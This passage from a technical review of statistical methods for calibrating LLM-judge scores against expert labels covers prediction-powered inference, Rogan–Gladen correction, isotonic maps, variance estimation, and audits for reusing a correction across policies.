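Policy A's judge has a correlation of 0.62, so with 400 labels, estimating λ adds negligible error. For 0/1 labels, the threshold also depends on how often the judge accepts responses and how often its accept and reject verdicts are each right. In an example by Mani and colleagues that covers a range of plausible judges, PPI++ was the best method across the whole range with 50 labels, but no method was with 20.

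Using the same labels to choose λ and to estimate θ also biases the estimate slightly. For policy A with a very large judged set, the bias is about 0.2/m, or 0.01 with 20 labels, which is small compared with a standard error of about 0.09. The effect on the interval is more of a concern, because λ is chosen to minimize the estimated variance in this particular sample, while the usual formula assumes λ was fixed in advance. On real datasets, Mani and colleagues found that the resulting intervals tended to be too narrow. Cross-fitting removes the bias and this source of overconfidence, but it estimates each λ from half as many labels.

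Eyre and Madras show that λ is the slope of a regression of the labels on the judge's scores, and that regression slopes are unreliable when there are few data points. They therefore use ridge regression, which adds a constant to the slope's denominator and so shrinks λ toward 0. On a set of scientific datasets, ridge regression matched or beat using the labels alone, whereas PPI++ sometimes did worse when there were very few labels. They also tested the methods on estimating how often language models refuse requests, a task for which a developer might label only a few dozen responses by hand.

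Evaluators can also choose λ before they see any labels, for example from a previous evaluation, which keeps the estimate exactly unbiased. The choice doesn't have to be very accurate. For policy A, any λ between 0.4 and 0.8 would give an interval narrower than ±0.040.

### When the judge has seen the labels

PPI also assumes that the judge is independent of the labelled set. An evaluator breaks this assumption by rewriting the judge's prompt until the judge's verdicts agree with the 400 labels. The residuals on those items are then smaller than they would be on new items, so the correction is too small and the interval too narrow.

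*Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows how far coverage can fall when researchers fit a prediction rule to the same labels they use for the correction. In a simulation, 95% intervals had coverage of about 58% when 10% of the items had labels, 84% at 20% and 91% at 30%. With cross-fitting, coverage was slightly too low at 10% and close to 95% from 20% upward. Choosing between five versions of a judge's prompt leaves far less room for overfitting than training a model does, so coverage probably falls less. It is still safer to set aside some labels for developing the judge and use the rest only for the correction.

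*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists two further assumptions: the labelled and unlabelled samples must be comparable, and the information needed for a prediction must be available for every item. A judge that refuses to score some responses can violate the second. If it mostly refuses to score harmful responses, dropping the unscored responses removes many of the policy's failures from the estimate.

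### Labels that aren't a random sample

Random labelling makes the mean residual on the labelled set an unbiased estimate of the mean residual over all items. The table shows each method's expected estimate when the evaluator of policy A chooses the 400 items in other ways and the true value is 0.60. "Group means" refers to the efficient estimator p̂ ĉ(1) + (1 − p̂) ĉ(0).

| Labelled items | PPI | Group means | Rogan–Gladen |
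|---|---|---|---|
| 400 at random | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 200 good and 200 bad | 0.560 | 0.538 | 0.600 |
| 200 accepted and 200 rejected by the judge | 0.657 | 0.600 | 0.747 |

If the labelled set has equal numbers of good and bad responses, it contains too many of the judge's false accepts, so PPI corrects too much. Rogan–Gladen is unaffected because it doesn't depend on that mix. If the labelled set instead has equal numbers of accepted and rejected responses, the false accepts and false rejects nearly cancel, so PPI makes almost no correction, and Rogan–Gladen is off by almost 15 points. Group means remain correct because they measure the share of good responses separately for each verdict.

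If the evaluator knows each item's probability of receiving a label, PPI can be repaired with inverse-probability weights. Let N be the total number of items and πᵢ the labelling probability of item i. The estimate becomes

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ(all items) Sᵢ + (1/N) Σ(labelled items) (Yᵢ − Sᵢ)/πᵢ

An item with a 1 in 50 chance of being labelled represents 50 items like it, so its residual gets a weight of 50. The judge accepts about 6,860 of policy A's 10,400 items and rejects about 3,540. If the evaluator labels 200 of each, an accepted item gets a weight of about 34 and a rejected item about 18. The weighted mean residual is −0.06 again, and the estimate returns to 0.60. Chen and colleagues propose an influence function of the same form for labelling probabilities that vary between items.

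The weights let evaluators label a larger share of some kinds of response, which can reduce the variance. But every item needs some chance of being labelled, and very small chances make the estimate volatile. If an item had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being labelled and the judge was wrong about it, that one label would move policy A's estimate by almost 10 points.

Weighting does not help when nobody knows each item's probability of being labelled, as with hand-picked hard cases or responses that users chose to report. A random sample can also stop being random during labelling. If physicians skip the longest answers, the labelled set no longer represents those answers.

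### No failures in the labelled set

PPI++ also has trouble with rare failures. For the policy that fails on 0.1% of prompts, with a judge that flags 1.1% of its responses, the experts find no failures in 67% of random samples of 400. All the labels are then the same, so their covariance with the judge's scores is 0, and so is the estimated λ. PPI++ then estimates a failure rate of 0 with an interval from 0 to 0, which is as falsely certain as the Wald interval.

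Unweighted PPI doesn't collapse in this way, but its result depends on how many harmless responses the judge happened to flag in the labelled set. With no failures among the labels, two false alarms give an estimate of 0.59%, and six give −0.41%. Chen and colleagues calculate their intervals on the log-odds scale, which keeps both ends between 0 and 1, but an estimate of exactly 0 has undefined log-odds.

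### Bayesian versions

Hofer and colleagues developed a Bayesian version of PPI that replaces the variance formula with simulation. It draws a plausible value for the judge's average score and another for the mean residual, given the data, and adds them. It repeats this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the sums as the interval. For PPI itself, this interval is almost identical to the ordinary one.

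This lets evaluators try other formulas without deriving a new variance each time. For judges that choose from a few fixed answers, Hofer and colleagues use a "chain rule" estimate, which combines how often the judge gives each answer with the share of responses given that answer that are good. They found that it improved substantially on PPI when the judge's answers were poorly calibrated. For a 0/1 judge, the chain rule is the formula p̂ ĉ(1) + (1 − p̂) ĉ(0). A gain over PPI is therefore expected, but in large samples the estimate should improve little on PPI++ with the best λ. They also developed stratified estimates, which correct the judge separately in different ranges of its scores.

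The Bayesian chain rule also helps when labels are few or failures are rare, because its interval always lies between 0 and 1 and never shrinks to a single point. Suppose the judge flagged four of the 400 labelled responses, and none of the 400 is a failure. With the weak prior that Hofer and colleagues use for proportions, the 95% interval for the failure rate would have an upper end of about 0.8%. That is far more sensible than 0, although the exact figure depends on the prior when no failures are observed. The same prior applied to the 400 labels alone would give an upper end of about 0.6%, so the judge's scores don't narrow the interval here.

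## Learning a map from judge scores to labels

Policy A's judge gives only 0 or 1, so the evaluator needs just two predicted labels, 0.82 for accepted responses and 0.18 for rejected ones. Many judges give graded scores such as 0.55 or 0.80. Each score may appear only a few times in the labelled set, which makes its mean label too noisy to use directly. The evaluator therefore fits a function f that turns any judge score S into a predicted label, and estimates θ by averaging f(S) over the judged set.

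### Isotonic regression

Landesberg and Narayan fit their maps with isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing function of the judge score with the smallest sum of squared differences from the labels. The method assumes only that a higher judge score never predicts a worse response.

Here are six invented responses, in order of judge score:

| Judge score | Label | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
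| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Mean: 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The algorithm goes down the list of labels and averages neighbours wherever a label is lower than the one before it. The first drop is from 0.60 to 0.25. Their average, 0.425, is still below the preceding 0.50, so the three labels form one group with a value of 0.45. The second drop is from 0.90 to 0.80, so both responses get the average, 0.85. The sum of squared errors is 0.35 for the raw judge scores and 0.07 for the fitted values.

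Each group's fitted value is the average of its own labels, so the fitted values have the same mean as the labels whatever the data. A mean error of zero on the labelled set therefore doesn't show whether the map is good. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used 300 expert-panel scores of model diagnoses, and 30 of ward diagnoses, to fit maps for three language-model judges that were stricter than the experts. The maps removed the mean difference from the experts by construction. They also narrowed the range of scores, because they raised the low scores but could not raise any score above the maximum of 5.

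A new response with a judge score of 0.75 would get a predicted label of 0.45. The map is flat beyond the range of labelled scores, so a response with a score of 0.10 would get 0.25, even if such responses are usually much worse. Landesberg and Narayan recommend against reporting a policy's value if the map is flat at the ends and more than 5% of the policy's scores fall outside the labelled range.

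### Adding response length

In the example, the response with a score of 0.80 has a label of only 0.25. Suppose it was unusually long and the judge favours long responses. The evaluator could subtract 0.1 from the judge score for every 100 words and sort the responses again:

| Words | Judge score | Adjusted score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
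| 100 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 300 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The labels now never fall as the adjusted score rises, so isotonic regression on the adjusted scores reproduces all six labels, and the mean is still 0.55. The adjustment was invented to suit these six responses, so the perfect fit is little evidence of accuracy on new ones.

Landesberg and Narayan estimate the adjustment from the labelled set in two stages. They first predict the label from the judge score and the response's length, using splines (smooth curves made of joined pieces) and a penalty on large coefficients. They then rank the responses by this prediction and fit isotonic regression to the ranks. The second stage preserves the mean whatever the first stage does. The first stage can follow a relationship that rises and then falls, for example if the judge gives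 its highest scores to flattering but unhelpful answers.

Length matters most when policies differ in how long their responses are. Suppose all the responses from two policies score 0.80, but short ones have a mean label of 0.70 and long ones 0.50. If 80% of one policy's responses are long and 20% of the other's are, the policies' true values are 0.54 and 0.66. A map based only on the score gives both policies the same value.

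### Why the map is an extra source of error

The fitted map depends on which responses happened to be in the labelled set. The variance of the estimate therefore has two parts:

Var(total) = Var(evaluation) + Var(calibration)

The evaluation variance comes from the sample of judge scores and would remain even if the evaluator knew the map exactly. The calibration variance comes from estimating the map.

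For policy A, the evaluation variance is 0.0000092 with 10,000 judge scores, and the calibration variance is 0.000369 with 400 labels. An evaluator who treats the fitted map as known would leave out the calibration variance and report an interval of ±0.006. The correct interval is ±0.038, so the reported interval would contain the true value only about 24% of the time. With 100,000 judge scores, that figure would fall to about 8%, because extra scores reduce the evaluation variance but not the calibration variance.

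### The delete-one-fold jackknife

The jackknife estimates the calibration variance by checking how much the result changes when some of the labels are missing:

1. Divide the labelled set into K folds of equal size.
2. Leave out one fold, refit the map on the rest and recalculate the policy's value. Do this for each fold.
3. Calculate the variance from the K estimates V₁, …, V_K and their mean V̄:

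Var(calibration) = [(K − 1)/K] Σ (V_k − V̄)²

Suppose five folds for policy A give estimates of 0.606, 0.593, 0.614, 0.588 and 0.599. Their mean is 0.600 and their squared deviations add up to 0.000426, so the calibration variance is 0.8 × 0.000426 = 0.00034. Adding the evaluation variance gives an interval of ±0.037, close to the correct width.

The formula multiplies the ordinary variance of the five estimates by four, because any two of them share most of their labels and so differ less than estimates from separate samples would. A variance based on five numbers is also imprecise. Even if the variance estimate were right on average, the usual 95% interval of ±1.96 standard errors would cover the true value only about 88% of the time with normally distributed errors.

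### Correcting the map's average error

The average of the fitted values is called the plug-in estimate. It can be biased because the map partly fits chance features of the labelled set, and the jackknife doesn't remove this bias. Landesberg and Narayan add a residual term:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ(all items) f̂(Sᵢ) + (1/m) Σ(labelled items) [Yᵢ − f̂₍₋ᵢ₎(Sᵢ)]

Here f̂ is the map fitted to the whole labelled set, and f̂₍₋ᵢ₎ is a map fitted without the fold that contains item i. The formula is PPI with predicted labels in place of the raw judge scores.

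As in PPI, each item's residual must come from a map fitted without that item's label. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) points out that the isotonic residual term is otherwise exactly zero. In the six-response example, the response scored 0.80 has a residual of 0.25 − 0.45 = −0.20 under the map fitted to all six. A map fitted to the other five predicts 0.60 if it carries forward the value from the nearest lower score, so the residual becomes 0.25 − 0.60 = −0.35.

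### The bootstrap that refits the map

The bootstrap measures both parts of the variance together:

1. Draw prompts at random with replacement until the new sample has as many prompts as the original. Keep each prompt's responses together, and redraw the sample if it contains fewer than 30 labels.
2. Refit the map on the labelled items in this sample and recalculate θ̂, including the residual term.
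3. Repeat this 2,000 times and report the middle 95% of the estimates as the interval.

Refitting the map on each bootstrap sample is essential, because reusing the original map would again leave the calibration variance out of the interval. Isotonic regression is fast and the judge doesn't have to score anything again, so refitting adds little computation.

### The Arena experiment

Landesberg and Narayan tested these methods on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Five policies answered every prompt:

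- The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with a standard system prompt.
- The clone used the same model and prompt with a different random seed.
- A third policy used the same model with a different system prompt.
- The "premium" policy was the larger Llama 3.1 405B.
- The "unhelpful" policy gave deliberately poor and confusing answers.

The judge was GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and the labeller was GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much per response. GPT-5 scored every response, so the researchers could hide most of its labels and compare each estimate with the mean of the full set. They tried sample sizes from 500 to 5,000 prompts and labelled shares from 5% to 100%, with 50 random repeats of each combination.

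| Estimate | Typical error | Pairs of policies in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 0.083 | 90.9% |
| Map from score | 0.022 | 91.8% |
| Map from score and length | 0.026 | 94.4% |

The typical error is the root mean squared error after the researchers subtracted an allowance for noise in the GPT-5 averages. It excludes the unhelpful policy, for which their audit found the map was wrong on average.

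Calibration reduced the error in the estimated values by more than two thirds but improved the ranking only slightly, because the raw scores already ranked most pairs correctly. Adding length to the map improved the ranking but made the values slightly less accurate. The ranking figures include the unhelpful policy, which is easy to recognise and appears in four of the ten pairs. If every method ranked those four pairs correctly, the raw scores ranked about 85% of the other pairs correctly and the map with length about 91%.

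The effect on the intervals was larger. None of the 95% intervals from raw scores contained the true value. A further comparison, with 250 to 2,500 prompts, gave these coverage rates for the calibrated estimates:

| Interval | 5% labelled | 25% labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Map treated as fixed | 15–28% | 35–52% |
| Jackknife | 70–89% | 83–86% |
| Refitting bootstrap with the residual term | 93–97% | 95–99% |

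With 5% labelled, the errors were on average nine times as spread out as the fixed-map intervals implied and three times as spread out as the jackknife intervals implied. The bootstrap intervals matched the spread of the errors. The last row changes both the interval and the estimate, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the residual term.

The paper's headline figure of 99% correct ordering comes from the largest sample, with 5% of the responses labelled. The average over all sample sizes and labelled shares is 94%. At the largest size, every repeat used all 4,961 prompts and therefore the same judge scores, so the repeats differed mainly in which responses had labels. The 99% figure therefore measures how reliably the method recovers the order of the policies on those responses, which is easier than recovering it on new prompts. One of the ten pairs is the base policy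 and its clone, whose "correct" order depends only on which responses the model happened to produce.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with the mean of the labels alone. In the headline setting, the evaluator has about 248 labels from the base policy. The mean of these labels alone would have a standard error of about 0.014, estimated from the spread of GPT-5's labels in a public sample of the data. Most of the possible reduction in labelling comes from applying the map to the other four policies without labelling their outputs, which works only if the map is right for them too.

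### What a threshold discards

An evaluator with graded scores can still use Rogan–Gladen by choosing a threshold and treating every response that scores above it as accepted. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.55 and 0.95 both count as accepted, even if responses scoring 0.95 are much more often good.

Suppose a judge gives four scores equally often, and the responses with those scores have mean labels of 0.25, 0.45, 0.75 and 0.95. The true value is 0.60. A threshold in the middle leaves two groups, with mean labels of 0.35 and 0.85. With 400 random 0/1 labels and unlimited judge scores, the 95% intervals are:

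| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±0.048 |
| Map from all four scores | ±0.040 |
| Map from the two groups | ±0.041 |
| Rogan–Gladen on the two groups | ±0.081 |

In this example, nearly all of Rogan–Gladen's extra interval width comes from its formula, and very little comes from thresholding the scores. Thresholding would discard more information if the mean label varied widely among scores on the same side of the threshold.

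Landesberg and Narayan compared the two approaches in a separate experiment on 9,999 pairs of Chatbot Arena responses, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and an average J of 0.41. They gave both methods the same number of labels, and for Rogan–Gladen they used the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend. Coverage was about 96% for both, but the average interval was ±0.015 for the map and ±0.135 for Rogan–Gladen. Trying other thresholds didn't help.

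A ninefold difference is surprisingly large. If the preferences were evenly split and J was close to 0.41 for every policy, the best use of the judge's 0/1 verdicts would give about ±0.055. Narrowing that to ±0.015 would require graded scores that explain about 94% of the variance in the labels. After thresholding, such scores would give at least 97% correct verdicts, and J would be above 0.9 rather than near 0.41. One possible explanation is that J was much lower for one of the three policies, which would greatly widen the average Rogan–Gladen interval. Other evaluators will probably see a smaller gain.

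Rogan–Gladen was less biased than the map when the first response's win rate in the labelled set differed from its rate across all the pairs, which is about 51%. When the rate in the labelled set was 30%, the map's estimate was too low by 0.14, and at 70% it was too high by 0.14. Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.007.

### Tests by other researchers

Landesberg and Narayan tested their own method, and independent evidence is still limited. Their main experiment used a model as the labeller, but they also tried the method on programming problems with unit tests as labels. When at least 10% of the responses had labels, calibration reduced the error by 32–84% for policies on which the map was right on average.

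*From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reanalysed a public sample from the Arena experiment with 480 labelled responses. The correlation between the judge's scores and GPT-5's labels was only 0.39, and 61% of the judge's scores were exactly 0.85. A map must give all of those responses the same predicted label unless it also uses another input, such as length. With a correlation of 0.39, a straight-line map would make the interval only about 8% narrower than using the labels alone.

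Sood suggests instead estimating how often one policy beats another, by fitting a map from the difference between two judge scores to the probability of winning. On 49 prompts with labelled responses from two policies, the judge gave both responses the same score 23 times and was right in 22 of the other 26. But 18 of those 26 involved the unhelpful policy, and the judge got all 18 right. In the eight comparisons between more similar policies, it was right four times, no better than chance. The sample is tiny, but it gives little evidence that this judge can rank policies of similar quality.

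Lyu and Thompson provide a more independent test, with human ratings and different judges. US workers rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant the response needed no edits. The researchers tested 33 judge configurations on 4,501 of these ratings. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the responses 3.23 points lower than the workers did on average, and rated 3% of them acceptable, while the workers rated 61% acceptable.

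On tasks left out of the fit, isotonic calibration reduced the average error to at most 0.003 points for every judge with nearly complete scores. But the calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings, so they can reduce the standard error by at most about 4%, no matter how many responses the judge scores. Each response had only one rating, so some of the unexplained variance comes from disagreement between workers. An evaluator estimating the workers' mean rating still has to average out that disagreement.

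The researchers then combined isotonic maps with a residual correction, using separate folds for the two steps. Their 95% intervals covered the true value 92–98% of the time, which supports using separate folds. But the intervals were wider than those from the human ratings alone at every number of labels they tried. Giving the raw judge scores a tuned weight instead, as in PPI++, did slightly better, but the standard deviation of the estimates still ranged from 4% lower to 2% higher than without a judge.

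The map must also predict the quantity the evaluator reports. Lyu and Thompson first fitted maps to the mean rating and counted the responses predicted to score 7 or more. The resulting share of acceptable responses was typically wrong by 10.7 percentage points, because predicted means vary less than individual ratings. A response with a predicted mean of 6.8 counts as unacceptable, even if more than half of the workers would give similar responses a 7 or higher. Maps fitted directly to whether each rating was at least 7 reduced the error to 0.1 points or less. Predicting the same acceptance probability for every response, without using a judge, did about as well.

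## Using one calibration for several policies

An evaluator who labels 400 responses from each of five policies needs 2,000 labels. Labelling only policy A's responses and applying the resulting correction to all five policies would save 1,600 labels, and later versions of the system would need no new ones. This works only if the correction learned from A's responses is also right for the other policies.

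### Two different assumptions

Rogan–Gladen and learned maps rely on different things staying the same:

- Rogan–Gladen assumes that the judge's behaviour given the truth is fixed. The judge must accept good responses at the same rate q1, and reject bad ones at the same rate q0, whichever policy wrote them.
- A learned map assumes that the truth given the judge's score is fixed. If 82% of the responses that the judge accepts from policy A are good, the same must be true of every other policy.

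Bayes' rule connects the two. The share of good responses among those the judge accepts is

c(1) = q1θ/[q1θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ)]

This share depends on θ as well as on the error rates, so two policies with different true values can't satisfy both assumptions unless the judge is perfect.

Two changes to policy A show the difference. In the first, an update lowers the share of good responses from 0.60 to 0.30 and leaves the judge's error rates alone. In the second, the policy gets another try whenever the judge rejects its first response. (Assume for simplicity that all prompts are equally hard.) The evaluator corrects the new scores with what they learned from the original policy A:

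| | Fewer good responses | Second try after a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's acceptance rate | 0.480 | 0.884 |
| True value | 0.300 | 0.744 |
| Rogan–Gladen with A's error rates | 0.300 | 0.974 |
| A's map | 0.484 | 0.744 |
| A's mean residual | 0.420 | 0.824 |

After the update, only 56% of accepted responses are good, so A's map is 18 points too high. With second tries, 82% of accepted responses are still good, but the judge's specificity has fallen from 0.70 to 0.37. The judge is the same, but the second tries have replaced most of the bad responses it would reject, so most of the remaining bad ones are those it accepts.

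In the first case, with fixed error rates, a reused map shows only a fraction of the true difference between two policies. That fraction is the share of the labels' variance that the map explains. For policy A's judge it is 0.62², or 0.385, so a 30-point drop looks like a drop of less than 12 points.

Lee and colleagues consider Rogan–Gladen's assumption more realistic because the same judge with the same prompt scores both sets of responses, while the share of good responses depends on how the responses were collected. In their simulation, the true value was 0.50 and the share of good responses in the labelled set ranged from 0.25 to 0.75. Only the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed unbiased. With policy A's error rates, for example, a map fitted to a labelled set with 25% good responses would give 0.32.

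Landesberg and Narayan confirmed this on real preferences, in the experiment where changing the mix of the labelled set moved the map's bias from −0.14 to +0.14 but left Rogan–Gladen's near zero. The labelled set's win rate was about 21 points too low at one end and 19 too high at the other, so the map removed only a quarter to a third of the mismatch. By the rule above, the judge's scores explained about the same share of the variance in the labels, far below the 94% that the map's very narrow intervals in the same experiment would require.

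Both tests changed the mix of good and bad items while leaving the judge's error rates the same, which suits Rogan–Gladen. They don't show that a judge has the same error rates on policies that answer the same prompts in different styles.

### Policies A and B with a shared correction

The judge's error rates do differ between policies A and B. The judge accepts 61.6% of B's responses, so Rogan–Gladen with A's error rates gives (0.616 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60 = 0.527. The other corrections also fail:

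| Correction applied to B | Estimate for B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw scores) | 0.616 | −0.044 |
| Rogan–Gladen with A's error rates | 0.527 | −0.073 |
| A's mean residual | 0.556 | −0.044 |
| A's map | 0.572 | −0.028 |
| True values | 0.640 | +0.040 |

Rogan–Gladen gives a worse answer here than no correction at all. When both policies use the same error rates, the specificity in the numerator cancels and the estimated difference is

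(p_B − p_A)/J

A shared Rogan–Gladen correction divides the difference between two policies' raw scores by J. If J is positive, this widens the gap but keeps the policies in the same order. With a 0/1 judge, sharing a map or a mean residual can't correct the order either. A shared map from graded scores sometimes can, because it may give more weight to differences between high scores than to differences between low ones.

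The shared estimate also looks convincing because its 95% interval is narrow, at −0.073 ± 0.024. The interval is narrow because much of the uncertainty about the error rates cancels along with the specificity. Measuring the error rates separately on 400 labels from each policy would widen the interval to ±0.085 but centre it on the right value.

Fiedler derives the bias from borrowing another policy's error rates. When A's rates are applied to B, it is

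[θ_B Δq1 − (1 − θ_B) Δq0]/J_A

where Δq1 and Δq0 are B's sensitivity and specificity minus A's. Here this is [0.64 × (−0.05) − 0.36 × 0.10]/0.60 = −0.113, which accounts for the whole gap between 0.640 and 0.527. The division by J makes the same mismatch more harmful with a weaker judge. If J_A were 0.20, the bias would be −0.34.

PPI++ still requires dividing by J. Suppose an evaluator takes the mean label of A's responses and adds λ times the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for B and A. If the judge's error rates are the same for both policies, that difference is J times the true difference, so λ must be 1/J for the estimate to be unbiased. Fiedler shows that this estimate is identical to the Rogan–Gladen estimate. PPI++ is more precise only when each policy has its own labels.

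The evaluator may not need more labels for that. With 200 labels from A and 200 from B, PPI++ would put B first about 85% of the time. If all 400 labels came from A and the evaluator applied the same Rogan–Gladen correction to both policies, B would almost never come first.

### Simulations with different judge quality

Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models with a true difference of 0.05, using a judge whose sensitivity and specificity were equal. Fiedler varied the judge's J on the first model and ΔJ, the difference in J between the two models.

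In one set of simulations, ΔJ was fixed at 0.05 and J varied. The shared Rogan–Gladen intervals had too little coverage even at moderate values of J, and their coverage got worse as J fell. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed much of the bias but gave wide intervals. PPI++ with separate labels kept coverage close to 95% throughout.

In the other set, J stayed at 0.3 on the first model while ΔJ rose from 0 to 0.3. At ΔJ = 0.3, the shared correction had a larger bias and lower coverage than the raw scores. These conditions favoured methods with separate labels, because the simulated data matched their assumptions.

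Real judges' sensitivity and specificity can also move in opposite directions between policies. The two changes then offset each other in J but add up in the bias, so ΔJ understates the problem. The judge's J is 0.60 on policy A and 0.65 on policy B, but using A's rates for B puts the estimate of B's value off by more than 11 points. If the judge's sensitivity were 0.05 lower on B than on A and its specificity 0.05 higher, ΔJ would be 0 but the bias would still be −0.083.

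### A reversed result on biology questions

Fiedler's test on real data compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer letter and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The true accuracy was known because the questions are multiple-choice.

A random third of the 717 biology questions provided the labels, and the rest served as the test set. The shared correction used only labels for Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were the current model and Gemma 3 a challenger with no labelling budget. On the test set, Gemma 3 answered 76.6% correctly and Qwen 71.8%, so the true difference was +0.048. The estimates, with 95% intervals, were:

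| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.115 (−0.165 to −0.063) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) | −0.066 (−0.641 to +0.346) |
| PPI++, separate, same number of labels as shared | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) | +0.137 (+0.042 to +0.224) |
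| PPI++, separate, twice as many labels | +0.142 (+0.090 to +0.195) | +0.133 (+0.082 to +0.185) |

The raw scores and the shared correction both favoured the wrong model, with intervals well away from zero. The main reason was that the judges' sensitivity differed between the models. Both judges rejected about a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers but only 1–3% of Qwen's. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, Fiedler's formula gives a bias of −0.28 for Gemma 3, out of a total error of −0.35.

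PPI++ got the order right but made the difference almost three times too large, and three of its four intervals missed the true value. Separate labels should make PPI++ nearly unbiased, so chance in how the questions were split is a likely explanation. With judges this weak, PPI++ stays close to the mean of the labels, and Gemma 3 seems to have done unusually well on the labelled third of the questions and Qwen unusually badly. All four estimates used that same third, so their errors are far from independent.

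The comparison also made the intervals look slightly worse than they were. Fiedler checked them against accuracy on the remaining 478 questions, and the difference between the models on a sample of that size has its own standard error of two to three points. Even allowing for this, an error of 9 or 10 points would be unusual.

### Warnings that the diagnostics give and miss

On biology, an evaluator who checked J first would have had plenty of warning. J was only 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers, and ΔJ was −0.29 and −0.35, with intervals that excluded zero.

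On the mathematics questions, there was no such warning. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, J was 0.64 for one model and 0.67 for the other, and the interval for ΔJ included zero. The models' true accuracies differed by only 0.003, but the shared correction put the difference at −0.057, with an interval of −0.106 to −0.010, and so wrongly indicated that Qwen was better. The judge's sensitivity was 0.041 lower for Gemma 3 and its specificity was 0.011 higher. These differences partly cancelled in J but added up in the estimated difference in accuracy.

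On engineering questions, Mistral Large had a specificity of 0.64 for Gemma 3 and 0.80 for Qwen. The interval for that difference excluded zero, but the interval for ΔJ didn't, because sensitivity seemed to differ in the opposite direction. The shared correction estimated the difference in accuracy at +0.208, when the true difference was +0.012. Comparing the two error rates separately would have revealed a problem that was not apparent from ΔJ.

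According to Fiedler, an interval for ΔJ that includes zero is necessary but not sufficient for sharing a correction. Calculating the interval also requires labels from both models, so sharing saves fewer labels. Sharing is more attractive when an evaluator has checked a judge on a family of models and expects to test many more like them.

### When the score improves and the outcome gets worse

Medicine has studied a similar problem for decades. After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in the late 1980s, enrolled patients in whom the drugs had already been shown to suppress these beats. Over about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

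A surrogate is a measure that stands in for an outcome that is slower or more expensive to observe. In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a surrogate that is correlated with the outcome, yet makes the outcome worse. Landesberg and Narayan apply the idea to judges. In a small example, replacing policy B with policy A raises the judge's score by 4.4 points and lowers the true value by 4 points, even though the judge is much more likely to accept good responses than bad ones under both policies.

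Economists also use surrogates, such as the surrogate index that Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang introduced in 2019, which combines several short-term outcomes to predict a long-term one. For a job-training programme, it might predict earnings many years later from earnings soon after the course. The index gives the programme's long-term effect under two main conditions: the programme affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term ones, and the relationship between the short-term and long-term outcomes is the same for the programme as in the data used to fit the prediction. The antiarrhythmic drugs violated the first condition because they harmed patients in ways that the count of irregular heartbeats didn't measure.

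A map from judge scores to labels is a surrogate index for policies. Economists often have to assume that the two conditions hold, because the long-term outcome doesn't exist yet. Evaluators of language models can usually check them by labeling some of the new policy's responses. To get the policy value right, they also need only the weaker transport condition, which is that the map's errors average zero on the new policy. The map can still be wrong about many individual responses.

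### The mean-residual audit

Landesberg and Narayan check transport separately for each policy:

1. Fit the map on labelled responses from a base policy.
2. Draw a random sample of the new policy's responses and label them. They suggest 50 to 200.
3. Subtract the map's prediction from each label and average these residuals.
4. Test whether the mean residual differs from zero, allowing for the uncertainty in the map itself and for the number of policies tested.
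5. If the test finds no difference, reuse the map. Otherwise, fit a new map for this policy or rely on its labels alone.

The mean residual is the negative of the map's bias, so the audit measures that bias directly. The same check works for a new month or a new group of users, where the relationship between scores and labels may be different.

In the Arena experiment, three policies passed: the clone, the one with a different system prompt, and the larger Llama model. The unhelpful policy failed with a mean residual of −0.31, so the map greatly overrated it. Landesberg and Narayan say that the policy was still ranked correctly, because its "corrected value" was about 0.48 and the others were at roughly 0.75. The 0.48 is presumably the value before correction. If it were the value after correction, the map would have given the policy 0.79 (0.48 + 0.31) and ranked it first.

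An instruction to confuse and mislead users is an easy case for an audit, and the labels came from GPT-5 rather than from people.

In the experiment with programming problems, the researchers fitted the map on GPT-4o's programs, with the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the judge. GPT-4o-mini failed the audit when it judged its own programs, with a mean residual of −0.065. They attribute the failure to the model judging itself and warn against using a model as its own judge without an audit.

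There is a simpler explanation. Suppose the map had ignored the judge and predicted GPT-4o's pass rate, 0.874, for every program:

| Policy | True pass rate | Audit result | Mean residual if the prediction were always 0.874 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, expert prompt | 0.872 | Passed | −0.002 |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 0.874 | Passed | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.809 | −0.065 | −0.065 |
| Deliberately faulty | 0.560 | −0.280 | −0.314 |

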